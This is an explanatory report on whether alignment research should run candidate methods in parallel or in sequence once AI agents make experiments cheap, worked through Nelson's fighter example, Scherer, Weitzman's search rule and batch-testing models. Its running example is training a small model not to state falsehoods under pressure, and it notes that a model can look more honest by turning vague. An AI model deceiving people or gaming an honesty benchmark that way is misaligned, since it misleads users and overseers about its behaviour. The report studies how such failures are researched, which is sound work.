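# Parallel and sequential strategies for alignment research when execution is cheap

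## What is being decided, and what does cheap execution change?

A research programme with several candidate methods for one problem can start them all at once, or it can try one, learn from the result and then choose the next. Economists were studying this choice long before software could do research. It now matters in AI alignment because AI agents write the code and run the experiments for much alignment research, at a small fraction of the cost of a human researcher.

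Suppose a team has ten ideas for reducing deception in a language model. Deception here means that the model, under pressure, states something false even though its other answers show that it has the correct information. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) sets this task for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. One of the human researchers recruited for the study proposed training the model to answer a question under pressure the way it answers the same question without pressure. A second idea might be to train it on matched pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and a third might be to alter its internal activations while it writes. Each idea is an approach, meaning a candidate method or line of research that might solve the problem. The team has to decide whether to run all ten today or run the first and see the result before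 running more.

Chen and colleagues trained every method for about half an hour on one H200, a data-centre chip. At that rate, testing ten approaches takes five hours in sequence or half an hour in parallel, and uses five chip-hours either way. A team that works in sequence can stop at the first idea that succeeds, and can redesign the fourth using what it learned from the first three. Running everything at once includes ideas the team would have dropped, but gives an answer up to four and a half hours sooner. Few teams would deliberate for long over five chip-hours, but the choice would need more thought if each trial took three weeks or an expert had to spend two days on each result.

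Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. The AI company Anthropic describes its own team's work as research on steering and controlling future powerful AI systems and on the risks they pose. For example, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and test whether auditors can find it, or they check whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually drove its answer. Some of these problems are outcome-gradable, meaning a program can score success automatically. Others are hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that alignment research involves many hard-to-supervise tasks.

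### Proposing, executing and evaluating

Research on any of these problems involves three kinds of work. Proposing means choosing a question and an approach to it. Execution means writing code, training models and running experiments to get a result. Evaluation means checking whether the result is correct and whether it does what it is meant to do.

For the deception idea above, the proposal was an argument that the model still holds the true belief under pressure but fails to express it, so training should make its answers the same with or without pressure. Execution meant collecting facts that the model reliably knows, writing versions of the questions that put the model under pressure, and training on roughly a thousand examples. Evaluation starts with a benchmark score, but a good score doesn't rule out several problems. A model that has learned to be vague can look more honest than it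 is. It may also have become worse at following instructions, or the gain may disappear on other kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues guarded against some of these problems with capability tests and a benchmark that the agents never saw.

Proposing, executing and evaluating research overlap. A careful researcher runs small tests while still deciding what to propose, and running a benchmark is execution work done for the purpose of evaluation. The distinction is still useful because the three now differ more in the resources they require.

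A parallel strategy means starting several approaches before anyone knows the result of any of them. A sequential strategy means waiting for one result before choosing the next approach. A team can mix the two by working in batches, such as testing three ideas and looking at the results before choosing three more. The number of workers doesn't determine which strategy a team follows. Ten agents who divide up the coding for a single idea are still working sequentially, because they are trying only one approach at a time.

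Most teams of agents combine parallel and sequential work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five automated alignment researchers (AARs) worked in parallel on each problem. AARs are AI agents that propose methods, run the experiments and iterate on the results. Each AAR tried one method after another and could read what the others had found. Anthropic counts more than 150 attempts on deception alone, so the practical decision there was mainly how many attempts to run at once.

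### What an hour of research costs

The usual cost figures come from two studies. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent work, or $22 per agent-hour, including model calls and computing for experiments. In August, Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AAR at roughly $4 an hour in model calls, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

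The $4 leaves out the cost of chips. This is fair when comparing labour with labour, since a human's experiments need chips too, but it overstates the gap between two research budgets. The two studies' agent figures differ by $18 an hour, which can stand in for the cost of experiments. Adding it to both sides brings the agent to $22 an hour and the human to $168, so the ratio falls from almost forty to one to under eight to one. The studies used different models and set-ups, so this is only a rough correction, but it goes in the right direction. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran agents on a model-training problem, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thought its own set-up wasteful.

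Other figures from 2026 vary widely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model calls per research question. The two main runs used between a third and two-fifths of the money, or about $7 to $9 an hour, excluding chips. R&D World reported that a repeat with a different model spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, which is about $60 an hour. In *ASI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on research tasks, one agent cost $684 a run and another cost $2,728 for nearly the same score. The cheapest work was in *rTaste* (October 2026), where agents proposed five small experiments at a time and other models ran them. The average cost per agent, including a rerun of each experiment, was $15.31, or about $3 per experiment.

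These prices will soon be out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, estimated that the price of AI had fallen thirteenfold in a year. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, give a fall of five- to tenfold a year for a fixed level of capability, but say the price of the most capable model has risen. A laboratory that always wants the newest model therefore saves much less. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointed out that the familiar charts of agents completing ever longer tasks leave out the cost of the work.

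Cheap hours of work also don't guarantee cheap results. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that agents generally either do a task for less than a human would charge or cannot do it at all, so extra spending soon stops helping. This fits METR's measurements on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A human contributor needs about 16 hours, or $2,400, to make a 1% improvement. Agents achieved more for the money only on budgets up to a limit between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Above that limit, spending on people achieved more. Those models were from mid-2026 and earlier, and newer ones may well get further. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering without human help, but the experts who graded the two resulting papers rejected both. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that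 execution has become cheap.

### What has stayed expensive

Large training runs are still expensive. METR notes that it may take millions of dollars of computing to find out whether a new method for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, helps a frontier model. Researchers can try the method in small runs instead, but it may behave differently at scale. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers far more than research, but it gives an idea of the competition for chips that alignment experiments on the largest models face.

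Cheap execution does not shorten every long experiment. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which an agent did the research on a neural network design. About 90% of that time went to training or waiting in a queue for chips, and 10% to the agent's own work, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only one week. More chips would have shortened the queue, but a single training run still takes a minimum amount of time, as does a study that must watch a system for a month. Serial time is the calendar time that a piece of work needs however many people or agents are assigned to it. Chen and colleagues expect it to matter more for alignment as the problems get harder, because some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably.

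Expert review also takes time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each needed specialists who could spend days on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira used agents to do research in optimisation theory and several physical sciences, with subscriptions costing $800 a month. Within weeks they had material for 45 papers, which they estimate would take them months to review. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two of them could read in a week. *The second half of harness design* (2026) argues more generally that a reliable finding costs more than the model calls used to produce it, because it also requires data preparation, verification and correction, which often take weeks or months.

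Review is not always the slow part. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking them up. But they had chosen a problem that could be scored automatically, and a human could still follow the agents' ideas.

Researchers disagree about what now limits alignment research. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the same study, suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for agents' poor sense of which ideas are promising. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the hard part is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. Africa's reason is that a human must still judge whether the precise question captures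 the original worry, so this difficulty in proposing research is also one of evaluating the question before anyone has an answer.

### Five quantities

Whether the team with ten ideas should run them all depends on five things.

The *cost per approach* is everything the team spends to get a usable result from one idea, including model calls, chips and checking. Checking is easy to leave out. If an approach takes one agent-hour at $22 and a researcher then needs two hours at $150 an hour to check it, the approach costs $322, and execution is about 7% of that.

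The *cost of delay* is what the team loses by finishing later, in the same units as the cost of research. If developers will release the model in a month, a fix that arrives in week five may be worth very little to that release. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters for a problem that nobody expects to meet for years. Putting a dollar figure on a late safety result is awkward, but a team that chooses between the two strategies has implicitly assumed one.

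*Learning between trials* is how much one result improves the choice or design of the next approach. Suppose the first trained model turns out vague instead of honest. In the next attempt, the team can include ordinary questions that the model must answer plainly. A team running all ten approaches at once would have had to think of this beforehand. If a trial returns only a pass or a fail, with no hint of the reason, the team learns little from waiting for it except whether to stop.

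*Correlation between approaches* is their tendency to succeed or fail together because they share an assumption, a method or a model. Several of the ten ideas may assume that the model still knows the truth under pressure. If it doesn't, those ideas all fail for the same reason, and the team had fewer than ten separate chances. Such overlap is plausible, since in the study by Chen and colleagues the best human idea for deception and the best agent idea had the same core mechanism.

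*Evaluation capacity* is how many results the team can evaluate in a given time, and how reliably. An automatic benchmark can score dozens of models in a day but be wrong about many of them, while a specialist may be right far more often but evaluate only two or three a week. If one expert needs two working days per result, evaluating ten results takes four weeks, even if the agents finished all ten on the first afternoon.

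## How many approaches should run at once when nobody knows which will work?

The simplest version of the problem leaves out three of the five quantities. It assumes that approaches succeed or fail independently, that an early test correctly shows which ones are good, and that the team learns nothing from a failed test about what to try next. The right number of approaches can then be calculated from just the cost per approach and the cost of delay. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked on this version in the 1950s.

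According to Hounshell's (1997) history of RAND, the institute had hoped to choose future weapons by systems analysis, comparing whole weapon systems on paper and picking the one with the best calculated result. In one of the first large studies, RAND's analysts recommended a huge fleet of cheap, conventional bombers and ignored how little material the United States then had for atomic bombs. Air Force officers hated the recommendation. A few RAND economists came to doubt that such calculations could ever allow for changes in technology. For the same reason, they objected to concurrent engineering, in which the Air Force would buy production equipment while a weapon was still being designed. Led by Burton Klein, they set out to learn how real projects had gone.

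Klein, Meckling and Mesthene (1958), in *Military Research and Development Policies*, drew on the histories of many postwar fighters and bombers and most postwar engines. Klein (1962) reported in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* that the evidence had grown to about fifty case studies, and that few of the projects had gone to plan. Of six then-recent fighters, four ended up with a different engine from the one their designers had planned around, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Of 24 weapon projects, only three kept their first choice of engine.

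Uncertainty about which design will work justifies trying several only if a developer can learn about them before paying for each in full. If a developer could learn nothing about a $100 million project without spending the whole $100 million, the best policy would be to fund only the most promising design. Klein found that early tests usually cost much less than the full project. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and predicted the engine's performance much better than a design study could, although serious problems might still appear after the developer had spent $150 million. A developer could therefore test several designs and pay in full for only one. Klein compared the task to solving a crime, where the detective wants to eliminate suspects quickly.

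Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, turned the idea into a mathematical model. RAND's summary of Nelson (1959), *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, gives three conditions that favour parallel projects: the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the complete system.

### Nelson's fighter

Nelson introduced the model with an example about a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) describes and criticises in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force has several designs and can't tell which are good. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4, the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months to produce a working fighter.

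With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. If the Air Force builds two prototypes at once, it can develop a good design unless both are poor, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million in later development.

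A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost, so the choice depends on what a month is worth. Nelson supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to finish a month sooner. The last column of the table adds the expected time, priced at $1 million a month, to the expected cost.

| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost ($m) | Expected months | Cost plus delay ($m) |
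|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Three prototypes are best, though only just. With no cost of delay, two would be best.

### What happens when prototypes get cheaper

The following calculation is this report's extension of Nelson's example. Suppose the Air Force builds n prototypes at once for k million dollars each. The probability that all of them turn out poor is 0.6^n.

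The prototypes cost kn. Development costs 50, plus another 50 if every design is poor, so its expected cost is 50 + 50(0.6)^n. The project takes 40 months, plus another 30 if every design is poor, which at $1 million a month adds 40 + 30(0.6)^n. The expected total, in millions of dollars, is:

kn + 90 + 80(0.6)^n

Going from n prototypes to n + 1 costs k and cuts the last term by 40%, which saves 32(0.6)^n. The Air Force should keep adding prototypes while this saving exceeds k.

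| Price of a prototype ($m) | Best number | Spending on prototypes ($m) | Expected total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 137.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 99.2 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | 91.4 |

A hundredfold fall in the price of a prototype only quadruples the number worth building. That number grows with the logarithm of the price cut, so each tenfold cut adds about four and a half prototypes. The growth is slow because an extra prototype helps only if all the others are poor, which becomes less likely with each addition. If each of the ten ideas for reducing deception had a 40% chance of working, the last three would matter only if the first seven all failed, which would happen about 3% of the time.

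Total spending on prototypes should therefore fall as they get cheaper. A manager who kept the old budget of $30 million after the price of a prototype fell to $1 million would build 30, for an expected total of $120 million. Building seven would have reduced that total to $99 million. The price k also has to include checking the result, which may not get cheaper when execution does.

The logarithm is less restrictive when success is rare. If only one design in twenty were good, the best number of prototypes would be 1 at a price of $10 million, 28 at $1 million and 72 at $100,000. Once the price was low, each further tenfold cut would add about 45 prototypes. The 150 or more attempts on deception that Anthropic counted would be far too many if each had a 40% chance of success and the agents learned nothing from them, but they could be reasonable if the chance were 1% or 2%, or if the agents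 learned as they went along.

The best number of prototypes to build at once also rises only slowly with the cost of delay. If delay costs $10 million a month instead of $1 million, and prototypes are back at their original price, the Air Force should build six at once instead of three.

### Trying designs in turn

Nelson's comparison covered only prototypes built at the same time. Scherer objects that the Air Force could also build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first design was poor. This is a purely sequential strategy, which Scherer calls a series strategy.

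Suppose the Air Force builds up to three prototypes one at a time, stopping when it finds a good design. It always pays for the first, pays for the second with probability 0.6 and pays for the third with probability 0.36, so it expects to build 1.96 prototypes at a cost of $19.6 million. If all three are poor, it develops the last one anyway. The chance of finding a good design is 78%, the same as with three at once, so expected development costs are the same $60.8 million. The expected total is $80.4 million, which is cheaper than any of Nelson's parallel options, but the fighter takes an expected 65.7 months.

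Building all three at once costs $10.4 million more than working in sequence and finishes 19.2 months sooner. The two plans break even when a month of delay costs about $540,000. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, the parallel plan is better by almost $9 million. Working in sequence would be better for an aircraft that nobody needed urgently.

The sequential plan saves money only because the Air Force may never have to build the second and third prototypes. If they cost $1 million each instead of $10 million, the saving shrinks to about $1 million, while the wait is still 19.2 months. Waiting is then worthwhile only if delay costs less than $54,000 a month, a tenth of the earlier threshold. Cheaper prototypes have a stronger effect on this threshold than on the best number of prototypes, which grows slowly. These figures hold only if each prototype still takes 20 months and a failure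 doesn't help with the next design. Scherer notes that the case for working in sequence is stronger when completed projects improve the prospects of later ones.

Between these extremes, a team can run approaches in batches. In a 1966 paper that Scherer summarises, each project had a 5% chance of success, and the planner wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule started 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five, and stopped as soon as one succeeded. The batches start small because an early success saves the planner from paying for the larger ones. Modest departures from this schedule raised the cost only slightly.

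### How much success is worth

Scherer also objects that Nelson treated delay as a fixed cost per month. Research usually leads to benefits that arrive over many years, and a late finish loses the benefits that would have come during the delay. For each possible completion date, the planner should therefore compare the discounted benefits after that date with the cost of finishing by then. Running more approaches at once makes sense when the yearly benefits are large, because each month of delay loses more.

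Scherer analyzed a case in which each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings in a fixed sum every year until year 25, and the planner discounts future money at 6% a year. When that sum was $7,500 or less, no number or timing of trials made a profit. At $25,000, the best single round had 108 trials. Doubling the sum to $50,000 raises that number to 177, by this reference's calculation. Halving the price of a trial would have almost the same effect, since the best number depends mainly on the ratio of the value of success to the price of a trial.

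Scherer then let the planner spread the trials over several rounds and stop after a success. The table gives the most profitable plan for each number of rounds, assuming benefits of $25,000 a year. The expected trials are calculated from Scherer's figures.

| Rounds | Most trials planned | Trials expected | Chance of success | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.42 |
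| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.92 |

With two rounds, the planner is willing to run up to 174 trials but expects to need only 123, because the first 87 have a good chance of including a success. Compared with a single round, this adds about fifteen trials on average and raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points. Scherer found that two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, while the third and fourth added little. The planner learned nothing in the first round that was useful for the second, so the gain came entirely from being able to stop after a success.

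Waiting is worthwhile here, though it wasn't for the fighter, because the extra 0.42 years cost at most about $10,000 in lost benefits, the price of ten trials. In Nelson's example, 19 months of delay cost almost as much as two prototypes. The choice depends on how the cost of waiting for a result compares with the cost of the trials that the result might make unnecessary. Both are small for agents whose experiments cost a few dollars and finish within the hour, so neither example settles whether those agents should run experiments in parallel or in sequence.

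### When some successes are worth far more than others

In the examples so far, the search ends once one approach succeeds. The Air Force needs only one fighter design. But a laboratory might be able to use several alignment methods together, and one of them might be worth far more than the rest. Scherer cites studies in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the sample's profits.

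To see how this affects the number of approaches to run, Scherer simulated throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff. The payoffs followed a lognormal distribution. The median was $1,000, but about one in six payoffs was above $10,000 and one in forty-four above $100,000. Every throw hit a random cell, and hitting the same cell again earned nothing. Scherer averaged the results over 40 boards. The best cell was worth $334,532 on average.

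When each throw cost $4,000 or less, the net payoff was highest at 100 throws, the largest number simulated. At $4,000, a player with perfect aim would have made only 29 throws, one at each cell worth more than that. A player who can't aim has to pay for many worthless hits to find the few valuable ones. At $6,000 a throw, the best number was 50, with an average net payoff of about $150,000. At $8,000, it was 20, with an average of about $81,000. A few very large payoffs dominated these averages, and Scherer attributes the peak at 20 throws partly to luck. Near the break-even cost, Scherer claims only that the best number is between 15 and 40.

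Each throw has a 1% chance of using up any given cell, so the expected value of the next throw falls by 1%. Halving the cost of a throw therefore adds about 69 throws, as long as the first throw was already worth its cost. The logarithm is the same as in the fighter example, but the numbers are much larger because each throw uses up so little of the board.

The simulation depends on two favourable assumptions. The player learns the exact value of every hit without any work, whereas a research team would have to evaluate each result. The throws are also independent, but Scherer warns that an organisation which prefers certain broad technical approaches will hit the same cells more often and get less value from the same number of throws.

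### The Manhattan Project and the fighters

The best-known parallel research programme came before this theory. In 1942 American planners had to decide how to make the material for an atomic bomb. Scherer counts five methods, each with an expected cost of about $100 million. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* counts four. Three would extract uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb, by gaseous diffusion, centrifuge or electromagnetic separation. The fourth would make plutonium in an early nuclear reactor. On 23 May, a committee could not identify a front-runner, so it recommended taking all four to full production planning as fast as possible.

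The planners' ranking of the methods kept changing. According to Scherer, the favourites in December 1941 were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. During trials the following year, vibration kept breaking parts of the model centrifuge, and by November 1942, Atomic Archive reports, a production plant looked impractical in the near future. The planners cancelled the centrifuge. Gaseous diffusion had not yet produced any uranium-235 either, and they ranked it below the electromagnetic plant and the first pile, but they kept working on it. It was later used together with electromagnetic separation to supply the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. If the planners had backed only the centrifuge in 1941, they would have lost most of a year. Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of low-income countries, but it would not have worked in time for the wartime project.

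The urgency of the war explains why the planners pursued so many methods at such expense. In other respects the project fits Nelson's model poorly. Testing was expensive, and in November the planners took the three surviving methods to full scale without first building pilot plants, as Atomic Archive describes. The project is also a single successful case, and nobody knows how a narrower programme would have done.

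RAND's own evidence was also disputed. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, Scherer, who was then studying weapons projects at Harvard, argued that Klein had exaggerated the uncertainty. He said many projects had missed their targets because contractors made optimistic promises to win approval, or because officials changed the plan. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical difficulties caused less than 30% of the overruns in time and cost. Klein replied that he would need much more evidence to accept this, and that early estimates were widely scattered as well as optimistic, so no standard correction could fix them. If Scherer was right, good planning could have replaced some of the parallel projects.

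Scherer also pointed to two drawbacks of parallel projects that Nelson's arithmetic leaves out. Parallel projects spread the best engineers thinly, and they produce alternatives faster than managers can choose between them. Scherer had seen decision-making break down for that reason. AI agents might ease the shortage of engineers, but they would make it even harder for managers to keep up with the alternatives.

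### Evidence from programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) comes close to showing what would have happened with more or fewer attempts at the same problem, which case histories can't show. It studied TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. TopCoder divided the hundreds of people who entered each contest into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room received the same three problems and had 75 minutes to solve them. A program scored the solutions, and people competed mainly against others in their own room. The number of competitors varied, partly because some people signed up and never appeared. The study compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the competitors' skill. It covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem pairs, almost all with 15 to 20 competitors.

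Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.63 points. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The best score fell by only 0.88 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Each additional person also added a chance of an excellent solution, which roughly made up for the lost effort.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single area, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard solution method. On these, each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.46 points. On problems that combined several areas, where the right method was less obvious, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2 points. That is a small gain, as the average winning score was 314.

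Two of the problems show that extra attempts help more when success is less certain. One was to find how many playing cards a builder could stack out over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. If attempts were independent, three people would produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time, so a sixteenth person could add almost nothing. The other was to find the chance of scoring in a basketball game, which combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it. At that rate, going from 15 people to 20 would raise the chance of at least one correct solution from 89% to 95%.

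The TopCoder problems were short puzzles written by professional designers, with a reliable test for every answer. Boudreau and colleagues expect many real innovation problems to be more uncertain, which would favour more attempts. We also can't tell from the contests whether three attempts are better than one, because almost every room had at least 15 people. The drop in average scores reflects people competing for rank and prizes. AI agents that share their findings and have no prize to win may show no such drop, so extra attempts by agents could help more than extra contestants did.

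## Does cheaper and faster execution favour more approaches or quicker learning?

In the fighter example, cheaper prototypes made it less worthwhile to wait for one result before starting the next design. That conclusion depended on every prototype still taking 20 months. AI agents often make tests quicker as well as cheaper, and waiting for a quick test causes little delay. So although lower prices favour running more approaches at once, shorter tests favour learning from each result before choosing the next approach.

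### Which approach to try first

A team that tries approaches one at a time has to choose what order to try them in. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher who faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. Opening a box costs money and takes time. The searcher knows the odds of each possible prize in every box, can stop at any point and keeps only the best prize found.

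The solution, known as Pandora's rule, gives each box a reservation price. This is the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box is only just worth the cost and the wait. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

In Weitzman's example, a research department has two possible technologies, alpha and omega, for making the same product more cheaply. It would use only one of them, and the interest rate is 10% a period. The reservation prices in the table follow from his formula.

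| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Value as the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The department should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher average saving. If omega succeeds, the department never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9. The difference is small, but the reasoning applies widely. A high chance of failure is no reason to put off a project if a good fallback will still be available.

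The rule is simpler when every success is worth the same: start with the approach that has the highest probability of success per dollar. Suppose one idea for reducing deception costs $20 to test and has a 40% chance of working, and another costs $5 and has a 15% chance. Testing the $5 idea first has an expected cost of 5 + 0.85 × 20 = $22, while testing the $20 idea first has an expected cost of 20 + 0.6 × 5 = $23.

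Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. If opening a box did reveal something, Weitzman thought it would probably help to start with one whose prize was highly correlated with the rest, but saw no simple rule for doing so. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later showed that reservation prices still give the best order for a large class of learning rules.

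Weitzman's model also excludes opening two boxes at once. Extending the example to allow this shows how price and duration pull in opposite directions:

| | Omega first, then alpha if needed | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Research costs halved | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| Durations halved | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| Both halved | 81.9 | 82.5 |

The department should start both projects if research costs half as much, but the case for starting with omega alone gets stronger if research takes half as long. If cost and time are both halved, the two plans are almost equal.

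### Batches and the length of a test

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) extended the search problem to batches of any size. An engineer has N candidate designs, one of which is best. Each test costs c and shows without error whether a candidate is the best. All the tests in a batch run at the same time, and each batch adds a delay cost, d. The engineer keeps testing until they find the best design.

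A failed test teaches the engineer only that one candidate is out, which makes each of the others more likely. The engineer should test the likeliest candidates first. The best number of batches, n, is the whole-number part of:

½ + √(¼ + 2cN/d)

The answer, n, must be between 1 and N. It includes an empty last batch, so the engineer runs n − 1 batches whenever n is above 1. Testing should be fully parallel when c/d is at most 1/N, and fully sequential when c/d exceeds (N + 1)/2. The upper limit is approximate because the derivation allows fractions of a candidate, but this hardly affects the cost.

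Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and a test and a round of delay each cost $100. The formula gives 14 batches, the last of which is empty. The engineer tests 14 candidates in the first round and slightly fewer in each later round. This takes an average of 55 tests and five rounds, which cost about $6,000. Testing everything at once costs $10,100 for 100 tests and one round. Testing one at a time also costs an average of $10,100, for 50.5 tests and 50.5 rounds.

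The batches shrink because moving a candidate to an earlier batch becomes less worthwhile as that batch grows. The move saves the engineer a round of waiting if that candidate turns out to be the best, but the engineer pays for an unnecessary test if another candidate in the earlier batch is the best. The larger the earlier batch already is, the more likely the test is to be unnecessary. When all candidates are equally likely to be the best, the two effects balance if each batch has d/c fewer candidates than the one before, which here means one fewer.

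The next table shows the effect of cutting a test's price, its duration or both by 99%. A shorter test reduces d because the engineer waits less in each round.

| Cost per test | Cost of delay per round | All at once | One at a time | The original 13 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $10,100 | $10,100 | $6,000 |
| $1 | $100 | **$200** | $5,100 | $555 |
| $100 | $1 | $10,001 | **$5,100** | $5,500 |
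| $1 | $1 | $101 | $101 | **$60** |

If only the price falls, the engineer should test everything at once, whereas if only the duration falls, the engineer should test one candidate at a time. If both fall to a hundredth, so does the total cost, but the best plan stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of price to duration, c/d.

Loch and colleagues give an industrial example of each change. Drug companies once made and tested five to ten compounds in each round. When new methods made this far cheaper, they began testing hundreds or thousands at a time. In the car industry, computer simulation almost eliminated the wait for some test results. In the resulting strategy, which Loch and colleagues call "fast-sequential", engineers run one quick test after another and waste fewer prototypes because they learn from each result.

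Cheaper tests can also lead a team to run more tests in sequence. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, asked how often developers should test a single design as it takes shape. In the simplest version of their model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of avoidable cost to the price of a test. If early testing could avoid $10,000 of cost and a test costs $100, developers should test ten times. At $1 a test, they should test 100 times, and their total spending on tests would fall from $1,000 to $100.

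### Learning more from a failure

Most research results do more than rule out one option. Loch and colleagues compare a search to the children's game in which players call out "warmer" as one child nears a hidden object. A sequential search can be very efficient on a smooth landscape with one peak, because every step shows which way to go next, whereas a failed step on flat ground with a single spike gives no direction. They suggest this is why engineers tend to work sequentially on well-understood problems, while chemists looking for a drug against Alzheimer's disease test many compounds at once.

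Suppose the 100 candidates are settings on a dial, and every failed test shows whether the right setting is higher or lower. The engineer can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes at most seven tests. At $100 a test and $100 a round, that costs at most $1,400, compared with $6,000 for the best plan without this information. But when tests are cheap and slow, even feedback this good may not be worth waiting for. If a test costs $1 and a round of delay still costs $100, seven rounds could cost $707, while testing all 100 settings at once costs $200.

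Alignment experiments probably fall between these extremes. How much a team learns from a failed experiment depends partly on whether anyone reads the model's answers as well as its score.

The model also assumes that tests are never wrong. The 1999 draft concludes that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, but the abstract of the published version, Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), states the opposite.

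### What an agent changes

An agent that works faster usually makes a test cheaper too, because the test takes fewer hours of work. Suppose a test takes t hours, an hour of work costs w and an hour of delay costs h. The test then costs c = wt and the delay costs d = ht, so their ratio is c/d = w/h, which doesn't depend on t. If an agent becomes ten times faster at the same hourly price, both costs fall tenfold and the best number of batches stays the same.

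Agents cost less per hour than people. Rough figures from Chen and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues are $22 an hour for an agent and $168 for a human, including experiments. If both worked the same hours, this would favour larger batches by a factor of almost eight. But an agent can work through the night, while a human works about a quarter of the hours in a week, so each hour of human work delays the project by about four calendar hours. The ratio c/d is therefore about 42/h for the human and 22/h for the agent, so switching to agents reduces it by a factor of less than two.

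With ten ideas for reducing deception, of which exactly one works, the formula gives these limits for the cost of a month's delay:

| | Human researcher | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test all ten at once if a month's delay costs at least | $307,000 | $161,000 |
| Test one at a time if a month's delay costs less than | $5,600 | $2,900 |

Between these limits, the team should work in batches. The exact figures depend on crude assumptions, since long experiments run overnight for humans too. But using agents instead of humans moves the limits much less than the eightfold difference in price suggests, and the ranges for agents and humans mostly overlap. A team would need to know its own cost of delay before changing its strategy.

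The calculation changes if the agent's work is only a small part of the test, as in the ten-week architecture project. Cheaper chips would make such an experiment less expensive but no quicker, which favours running more at once.

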